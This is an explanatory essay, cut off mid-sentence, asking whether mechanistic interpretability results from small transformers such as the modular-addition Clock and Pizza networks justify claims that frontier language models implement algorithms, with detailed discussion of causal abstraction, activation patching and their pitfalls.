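# Do Findings in Small Models Show That Frontier Language Models Implement Algorithms?

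## The argument from small models to frontier models

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models on vast collections of writing and use them to build chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Almost all of them are transformers, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, and nobody can yet fully describe it for the largest models.

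Researchers have analyzed some very small transformers that only add numbers, and have found exact, compact procedures in the weights. Some writers infer that the largest language models implement algorithms too. An algorithm here is a compact procedure over intermediate quantities that gives the right answer across a whole stated domain, including inputs absent from the training data. The inference matters in practice because a model that has only stored answers or rules of thumb should fail on sufficiently unfamiliar problems, while a model with the right algorithm should still solve them.

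### What is inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as reading from and writing to a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer writes by adding its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

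Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. For the token at position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight A_ij and computes the weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is what the head reads from the stream at j. It then writes a transformed copy of r_i into the stream at i. MLP layers pass each position's vector separately through a bank of artificial neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

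A model uses these same reads and writes for whatever it does with addition, grammar or chess. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how. Neel Nanda, who works in the field, compared this on the podcast AXRP in 2023 to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. The goal is to find the steps that lead from the input, through intermediate results, to the output. The usual unit of explanation is a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task.

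The networks differ enormously in size. Small models have up to some tens of millions of parameters, and researchers often train them on a single task. The best-known addition transformer has roughly 200,000 parameters. Mid-sized models are general language models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date. GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is about 14 million times as many as the addition transformer has.

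Access is a further obstacle, because companies usually keep the weights of frontier models private. In the ranking that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces for 1 September 2026, the four most capable models are closed and the next four are open. Outsiders who want to understand the most capable models therefore have to extrapolate from models whose weights are available. Access has improved, however. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot has published Kimi K3's full weights and a technical report. For such a model, the remaining obstacle is the amount of work needed to analyse it.

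### Pattern matchers, lookup tables and parrots

The inference from small models to large ones developed as a reply to people who thought there was little to find inside language models. Erich Grunewald's essay *Against LLM Reductionism*, published in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, is a clear public version of that reply. It starts from three dismissive descriptions of language models. The first is that they are shallow pattern matchers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, wrote that they "match patterns, draw from massive statistical databases of human language". The second is that they are giant lookup tables, which map inputs to stored outputs. The third, from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, is that they are "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together word sequences from their training data, partly by chance and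 without reference to meaning.

Grunewald accepts that language models probably contain many components that detect patterns, that nearly all their training text comes from the internet, and that they often rely on memorised material. He rejects what the word "just" implies, which is that the models only memorise, never infer an abstract rule, and must fail on data unlike their training data. Kelly makes a related complaint in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, arguing that the phrase "pattern matching" describes the pressure that shapes a model during training, not the model that results.

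The lookup-table claim, taken literally, is easy to test by counting. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits. If every one of Kimi K3's parameters stored the sum of one pair, the table would cover about one pair in 36 million. A model that reliably adds arbitrary ten-digit numbers must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored sums. It could be running an algorithm, but it could also be using a bag of heuristics, meaning many rules that each favour the right answer on part of the domain and whose contributions add up to an answer, with no ordered procedure behind them. For example, one rule might favour sums near 100 when the two numbers are near 40 and 60, and another might favour sums ending in 8 when the last digits are 3 and 5. Much of the argument about parrots and tables leaves out this middle case, though it is the serious rival to the algorithmic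 view.

"Stochastic parrot" is harder to pin down because people use it for different objections. A table in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the charge of brittle pattern-matching from charges that the models lack genuine goals, normative accountability, or some non-computational ingredient. Only the charges about brittleness and about the wrong kind of internal process have much to do with algorithms. Some older predictions were concrete, and they failed. A comment under the essay recalls that Bender and Alexander Koller, in a well-known 2020 paper, said no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

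Such examples have not settled the dispute. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) opens by observing that people still claim LLMs are just that, and *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) describes a field split between those who expect superintelligence and those who see mimicry.

### The premises

Written out, the continuity argument runs as follows:

1. Small transformers learn algorithms.
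2. Frontier models share the architecture and the training method of small transformers.
3. The mechanisms inside transformers change gradually with size.
4. Therefore frontier models implement algorithms.

Grunewald describes two small networks that learned to add. One is the 200,000-parameter transformer, which does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) by turning numbers into rotations about a circle. The other has 422 parameters and adds binary numbers. He says that because these networks are similar in architecture to language models, their success looks like strong evidence that language models can "in principle and practice find fully general algorithms". He does not number his premises, and he never states the one about gradual change.

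The second example supports his argument less than he supposes, because it shows nothing about transformers. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a plain three-layer network with no attention heads or residual stream, whose first layer uses an activation function that its builder designed for binary logic. The builder expected to find logic gates but found something like a digital-to-analogue converter, which shows that training can find a clever procedure nobody planned.

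Small models and frontier models share an architecture and training method only in broad terms. Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and some of its attention layers are of a new type, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The larger difference is in the data. Grunewald admits "important disanalogies", which he explains in a footnote. The addition transformer was trained only on addition, whereas addition is a tiny fraction of a language model's training text, and any general rule for it must compete for space in the weights with other general rules and memorised facts. He expects language models to learn such rules anyway, only much more slowly. His only support for this is that he sees no reason against it, but the competition for weights may be one.

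His own evidence counts against gradual change. He cites sudden improvements, or phase changes: a language model that abruptly got better during training at using earlier parts of its input, and arithmetic scores that jumped once models passed a certain size. He argues that such jumps seem hard to reconcile with pure memorisation and might mark the moment when a general algorithm forms. He also offers another explanation, that some tasks allow no partial success, so steady underlying progress can look like a sudden jump. But if the jumps do mark new mechanisms, then mechanisms can appear suddenly as models grow, and a new one can also displace an old one. The continuity argument requires mechanisms to persist across seven orders of magnitude, and a record of abrupt transitions is poor support for that.

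Grunewald acknowledges that he had little direct evidence of algorithms inside large language models, calling it "scantier" because the models are so enormous. His best behavioural evidence was a Google model that, after extra training on technical text, solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems and did no worse when researchers changed the wording or the numbers. He adds that nobody had looked inside the model and found an algorithm. He mainly defends the modest claim that nobody in 2023 was entitled to be confident that language models only memorise. A reader can accept that claim and still not know whether frontier models implement algorithms.

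### Toy language models and universality

Some small models resemble large ones more than an addition network does. Toy language models are transformers of one to four layers trained on ordinary text and code, as large models are, so the objection about data is much weaker for them. Nanda argues for studying them partly because some circuits recur in bigger models, where researchers who have seen them in a toy model can recognise them. The main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. He also argues that working on toy models teaches researchers which concepts are useful and which tools are misleading. He concedes that nobody ultimately cares about toy models and reports that some techniques that work well on them carry over poorly. He still bets that the lessons transfer often enough to be worth the effort, provided somebody keeps checking that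 they do.

The AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Nanda how far insights from small models would apply to models of other sizes. Nanda answered that he was confused about it too, and that it was an empirical question without much data. The main data point was that he and his colleagues had found induction heads in every transformer they had examined. The largest of these had about 13 billion parameters, when GPT-3 already had more than ten times as many.

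In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied, each added layer changed the kind of computation the model could do. A transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. One with a single attention layer and no MLP layers can also learn "skip-trigrams", statistics of the form "if A occurred earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more likely". It would be about right to call such a network a lookup table. Induction heads, which are more like an algorithm, need at least two attention layers. This pattern is encouraging for the idea that larger models do cleverer things, but less so for the idea that one can tell what they do by studying smaller ones. The analysis also left out MLP layers, which every full-scale language model contains and which the team had had much less success in understanding.

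A general reason for different networks to arrive at the same mechanisms would connect findings in small models to frontier models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed one, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares universality to the way different species have similar organs, since networks with different architectures and training data seem to develop similar parts.

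Olah and colleagues called the universality hypothesis speculative and the evidence for it "anecdotal". It was the last of their three claims about neural networks, which they modelled on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's last claim turned out to be badly wrong. All their cases came from networks that classify images. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four architectures, and a couple of such low-level features also appeared after training on a different set of pictures. They left open whether these cases were typical or exceptional.

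They also specified what it would take to prove universality. Correlated activity is not enough, since a fur detector and a dog detector will fire on many of the same photographs. Researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, find those same features in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. They thought that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one by one and hope that these stopped changing every year.

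Even if universality were confirmed, it would not establish premise 3. The four image networks all did roughly the same job, and none was millions of times larger than another, whereas an addition network and a frontier model differ in task, data and size.

### Four different conclusions

"Frontier models implement algorithms" can mean any of the following, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another:

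- Frontier models can implement algorithms.
- They implement an algorithm for at least one task.
- They implement algorithms for most of what they do.
- They use the very algorithm that researchers found in a small model.

The claim about most tasks and the claim about the same algorithm each imply the claim about at least one task, and therefore that the models can implement algorithms. Neither of the two stronger claims implies the other. If mechanisms persist unchanged as models grow, the continuity argument supports the claim about the same algorithm. If only the general tendency to learn algorithms persists, it supports the claim about at least one task. It doesn't support the claim about most tasks in either case, because premise 1 rests on tasks that researchers chose for their clean rules.

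To show that transformers can implement an algorithm, it is enough to write down weights that do so. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs, with no addition-specific code outside the network. One entrant set ten parameters by hand and scored 100%. A frontier model has ample room for a computation of that size. Training might not find such weights, so the challenge ranks trained networks separately, and one with 62 parameters also scored 100%. These results show that transformers can implement addition, but they are very weak evidence about what any actual language model does.

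To show that frontier models implement algorithms, someone has to look inside one for at least one task. The investigator would name the intermediate quantities of a proposed procedure, locate them in the network, change them, and check that the output changes as it should if the model follows the procedure, on inputs from the whole domain. One clean case would be enough, even if the model handled many other tasks by guesswork. Findings in small models make it more likely in advance that such a case exists, but they can't substitute for finding one.

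Testing the claim about most tasks requires a sample and a rule for counting. The answer could depend heavily on whether one counts tasks, tokens, or shares of the computation. Elhage and colleagues mention that a transformer's most direct path, from token to prediction, helps store facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". No compact procedure produces that association, so a model has to store it, and ordinary text is full of such cases. Even a long collection of circuits for arithmetic and sequence-copying would be a poor guide to the rest, and Grunewald himself thinks general algorithms are much easier to find in arithmetic than in creative writing.

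Correct answers don't show that a frontier model uses the same algorithm as a small one, because schoolbook carrying, the rotations of the modular addition transformer and the analogue trick of the 422-parameter network all produce right sums. One would need to match the intermediate quantities in the two networks step by step, much as Olah's team demanded for circuits in image models. They may not match, since even small networks trained on one simple problem can learn a surprising variety of solutions, according to a research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. The tasks also differ, because ordinary sums don't wrap around as modular ones do. A frontier model could contain no trace of the small model's procedure and still add by a different algorithm.

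## What it takes to show that a network implements an algorithm

Looking inside a model can settle whether it implements an algorithm only if some possible model would fail the test, and no model would fail under the usual definition. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), which calls for machine-learning researchers to find out which algorithms language models use, defines an algorithm as a "finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs". A transformer is a finite list of multiplications, additions and other standard operations, so it qualifies even with random weights. A lookup table also qualifies (find the row, read off the entry), as does a bag of heuristics (apply each rule, add up the votes, pick the winner). Every function on a finite set of inputs has an algorithm in this sense, because someone could in principle write out the table.

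The claim that a network implements an algorithm has a weak, a causal and a general version. The weak version is that the network performs some computation, which is uninteresting because it is true of every network. The causal version is that a compact procedure describes how the network reaches its answers, and that the network uses the procedure's intermediate quantities, so changing one of them changes the answer as the procedure implies. The general version adds that the procedure keeps giving right answers outside the range of the training data, such as on longer numbers.

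The compactness requirement rules out a lookup table, which needs a separate entry for every sum. The schoolbook method needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. A bag of heuristics is harder to rule out because its rules also play a causal role, so deleting one changes some answers. It still doesn't satisfy the causal claim, because it isn't a compact procedure. Mid-sized models may do arithmetic this way.

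The natural evidence for the general claim is the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The causal claim requires interventions inside the network and an account of what it means for a physical process to match a procedure. Philosophers had trouble giving such an account long before transformers existed.

### The rock and the word processor

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. John Searle similarly claimed, as Shagrir recounts, that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar. If they were right, the claim that a network implements addition would be true but worthless, because it would be equally true of any other ordinary physical system.

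Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, restates Putnam's proof using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Chalmers divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and calls the rock's states in them s₁ to s₇. To match a machine that alternates between states A and B, he defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then passes through ABABABA, and grouping its states differently would give any other sequence.

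Chalmers replies that the grouping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from an A-state to a B-state however it got into the A-state, and it would also need physical counterparts for the machine's transitions that didn't occur on that run. Slightly different weather would have put the rock in a completely different state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a related objection from Jack Copeland, that Putnam picks the computation first and then groups the rock's states to fit it, so the computational structure comes entirely from whoever draws up the mapping.

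Chalmers also shows that counterfactuals alone are not enough. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine also has a recorder that stores all its inputs and a dial that can be set to any of many positions, there is a mapping under which it implements the second, counterfactuals included. The recorder's state contains everything about the inputs, so the mapping itself can do the prime-checking. Chalmers therefore requires that the machine's state consist of several parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the machine's rules prescribe. Very few systems meet that condition for a complicated machine.

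The recorder matters because a transformer has something like one. Its residual stream can retain far more about the input than any one procedure needs, and a sufficiently ingenious mapping can use all of it.

### Replacing a carry

Neural networks have one great advantage over rocks and brains, which is that researchers can rerun them as often as they like with any internal number changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this to turn Chalmers's idea into a precise definition. They treat both the network L and the proposed algorithm H as causal models, that is, sets of variables with a fixed rule for computing each from others. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal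 abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set. In words: intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm, and the outcome is the same. To implement an algorithm, on their account, is to stand in this relation to it, after an admissible change of coordinates if necessary.

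The standard intervention is activation patching, which Geiger and his co-authors call an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a source input and saves an internal activation. They then run the network on a base input, replace the corresponding activation with the saved one, let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

Suppose the base problem is 27 + 15 and the source problem is 21 + 15. In the base, the schoolbook method adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and adds 2 + 1 + 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. In the source, 1 + 5 makes 6, nothing carries, and the answer is 36. If the network has a carry variable and the researcher has found it, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the output from 42 to 32, because the last digit stays at 2 and the tens digit drops by one. That result would be informative because 32 is the wrong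 answer to both problems. If the output remains 42, the patched activation doesn't hold a carry that the network uses. If it becomes 36, the researcher has probably copied most of the source problem along with the carry.

One such success proves little, though. Suppose a network has no carry and instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. If we patch in the rough estimate from 21 + 15, about 36, and keep the last digit 2, the network should answer 32, the nearest number ending in 2. The carry algorithm predicts the same answer. Patching from 61 + 15, which also has no carry, would distinguish the two. The carry algorithm still predicts 32, but the rough-estimate network should answer 72.

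Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share on which the patched network agrees with the patched algorithm. For M pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/M) Σₙ 1[N(bₙ ← sₙ) = A(bₙ ← sₙ)]

Here N(bₙ ← sₙ) is the network's answer to the base after the patch, A(bₙ ← sₙ) is the algorithm's answer after the matching replacement, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

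The raw percentage can make a bad hypothesis look better than it is. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so two randomly chosen problems have the same carry about 50.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²). When the carries match, patching should change nothing under the algorithm. A researcher who patches an irrelevant neuron in a network that adds perfectly will therefore score about 50%. It is more informative to look at the pairs whose carries differ.

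Scores below 100% raise a different problem. Strictly speaking, a network that departs from the carry algorithm on a few inputs implements a different algorithm that includes those errors. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the carry algorithm may still explain more, and that the exceptions can be treated as cases where the network misrepresents its input, for example by registering a carry where there is none. This seems reasonable for a few exceptions but less so as their number grows, and the definition doesn't set a cutoff.

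### Where to patch

All this assumes that the researcher knows where in the network the carry is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of finding it. The researcher can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it does, or propose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables.

People who start from the circuit usually patch or remove components one at a time to see which ones matter, because there are far too many possible subsets to test them all. They then measure the circuit's error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model. Faithfulness in the fuller sense also requires that the parts left out make no difference. A faithful circuit shows where the computation happens but not what the computation is. For example, the part of a network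 that stores a lookup table would be perfectly faithful for the questions in the table.

Working out what a circuit does by watching it is risky, as the case study in *Position* illustrates. Eberle and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a goal. They wanted to know whether the models ran a textbook search, either breadth-first (check every room one door away, then every room two doors away) or depth-first (follow one route to its end, then back up). They took the two rooms with the most similar internal vectors at each layer as that layer's step. On average, 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first search in the right order and 24% matched a depth-first one. They infer that the models probably don't search exhaustively. That may be right, but the comparison assumes that each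 layer examines one pair of rooms, and they didn't change a room's vector to see whether the answer changed. The results are evidence against one particular way of running those searches, but provide little evidence about the causal claim.

Starting from the algorithm brings its own difficulty: a trained network rarely keeps a variable in a neuron of its own. Geiger and various co-authors ran into this with a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, meaning both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two verdicts. No set of individual neurons behaved like the verdicts, but after a rotation of the space of activations, some of the new axes did. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the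 method in general form, and for the carry it would go like this:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and decide how many dimensions, k, the carry may occupy.
2. Multiply the activation vector h at that place by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates it without stretching it. Treat the first k coordinates of Wh as the carry.
3. For a base and a source, overwrite the base's first k coordinates with the source's, undo the rotation, and let the network finish.
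4. Compute what the carry algorithm would answer after the same swap. Adjust W by gradient descent so that the network gives that answer a higher probability, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

Adjusting W to produce the hoped-for answer should make anyone who has read Copeland on rocks uneasy.

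### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows W to be any reversible map, not just a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard say only that the map should come from a "suitable class". In 2025 Sutter, Minder and their co-authors proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few further conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as text is. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and every output must be reachable from some state of every layer. The network must also have enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables. Large language models come close to meeting all these conditions.

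Roughly, the theorem holds because, as with Chalmers's recorder, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and put the network into a state that produces the same output.

Their experiments are more alarming than the theorem, because the trick also worked on networks that can't do the task. The task is to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones ever learned the task. Yet flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right at around training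 step 3,000, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from step zero. A network with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied it.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores followed the model's performance fairly closely through training, as one would hope. The restriction also has some independent support. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is encoded non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear codes in small recurrent networks. But Sutter and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, and they see no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They also found that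 linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

The other remedy is to test on held-out inputs, but the choice of inputs matters a great deal. The flexible maps generalised well to new test sentences, but their accuracy collapsed when those sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the fitting. Holding out random pairs of problems is therefore too easy a test. For the carry, a researcher could fit the map without any problem whose last digits are 7 and 5, then test it on those problems. A map that had memorised which digits carry would fail. With little extra work, the researcher could also fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If that map scores just as high, the original score is no evidence about the trained network.

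Even linear maps can mislead, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. No competent model of English does this, yet they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the hypothesis predicts. The model contains one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another, unrelated direction that pushes the verb towards the plural. The map links the two, so that a difference along the first produces a push along the second.

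They then looked for the carry in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with swaps much like the one above: patch the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, and the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Pure rotations failed to find a carry. A slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to just two of the new coordinates, succeeded well. But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions altogether, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, against 99.1% before, and deleting two random dimensions did about as little damage. They could also tie the direction that separates carrying from non-carrying problems to shifts of amounts other than ten. The supposed carry was a lever that could change the answer, and the model hardly used it when adding. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

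This search didn't find a carry in Llama 3.1, though the model may still use one. The result does mean that turning 42 into 32, even on thousands of pairs, isn't enough to establish the causal claim. The researcher also has to show that addition gets worse when the proposed carry is removed.

### Several explanations of one network

Competing hypotheses can pass these tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and their co-authors trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for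 each. They found 159 places where one or the other aligned with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks could be explained in more ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Frontier models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so these results don't settle whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

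One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two explanations both predict what the network will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either, as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an otherwise equal rival. They see more promise in stricter tests that account for everything in the network, including a causal reason for ignoring whatever the explanation leaves out. The definitions alone don't guarantee uniqueness. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed network and a fixed algorithm can have more than one valid alignment.

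To show that a frontier model uses the same algorithm found in a small one, researchers need to exclude other algorithms, and the XOR results show that passing the usual tests may not do that. This is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the model implements some algorithm for addition. Several candidates can remain, provided that each is compact and no bag of heuristics passes the same tests.

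XOR is also an unusually easy test for a wrong explanation to pass, because it has only four possible inputs. For the same reason, its lookup table is about as short as any procedure for computing it. Two-digit addition has 10,000 problems and 100 million pairs of base and source inputs, each of which could expose a false hypothesis. That should rule out many of the rival explanations. But Méloux and his co-authors reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why, and enumeration can't settle the question because it is only feasible for networks about as small as theirs.

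## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

The modular addition transformer has roughly 200,000 parameters, so nobody can list every possible explanation of how it works. But it has only 12,769 possible inputs, which researchers can check one by one, and mathematicians understand the task well enough to suggest what to look for.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network receives the tokens "a", "b" and "=", and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

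The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs, as a table of stored sums would. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". A stored table can't explain the rise, because even one that used the rule a + b = b + a would cover only about 30% of the test pairs.

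Nanda and colleagues read the following procedure off the weights:

1. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Place the inputs on a circle at the angles wa and wb, by storing the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Add the angles, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
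4. Do this for several frequencies at once and add up the scores. The candidate with the highest total wins.

The embedding carries out step 1, the attention and MLP layers carry out step 2, and the output matrices do the rest. Later papers call this the Clock algorithm because it adds angles the way people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

A smaller case shows why several frequencies help. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves 2. The score of candidate c at frequency k is cos(2πk(9−c)/7):

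| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 0.38 behind. With k = 2, the numbers sit in a different order around the circle, so the runners-up are 5 and 6. Adding the two scores widens the margin to 1.60, because only the right answer scores high at both frequencies.

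The extra frequencies matter far more when the modulus is 113. At any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. With the trained network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

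The network's embedding consists almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These waves were not built into the training data or the architecture. The matrix that turns the activity of the 512 MLP neurons into scores has only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along those ten directions, between 93% and 98% of its variation matched cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), the intermediate quantities in step 2.

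They then deleted parts of the computation. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's loss, a measure of error. Removing those ten and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss substantially, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. The supposed carry in Llama 3.1 failed this kind of test.

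The network therefore relies on these waves and almost nothing else, which is strong evidence for a compact procedure. The ablations provide less evidence about step 2, because they don't distinguish between different ways of combining the waves for a with the waves for b.

### How the network came to generalise

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, they could trace how it formed using saved copies of the network. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs, and the five frequencies played no part. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting those frequencies did more and more harm to performance on the training pairs, so the network was coming to rely on them even for sums it had already memorised. Test performance barely improved until the next few thousand passes, when it rose suddenly as the remains of the memorised solution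 disappeared.

Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, caused the disappearance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes one explanation of grokking in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and the two differ in how efficiently they use the weights that the penalty allows.

This result weakens one argument against gradual change, that language models sometimes improve abruptly. Accuracy can jump suddenly even when progress inside the network has been smooth for thousands of training steps. But this progress happened during the training of a single network, so it isn't evidence that mechanisms also change smoothly from a small network to a large one.

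### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that similar networks can combine the waves differently. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention weights so that each token always counted equally. This makes step 2 of the Clock harder, because that step multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can multiply because its weights depend on the input. The MLP neurons can't easily do so because they are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

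The transformers with fixed attention learned to add anyway. They average the two points on the circle, which requires no multiplication. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the direction of the midpoint. The lines for the different answers cut the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza. The midpoint lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite, and the network corrects for this with absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

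The score for candidate c then comes out as

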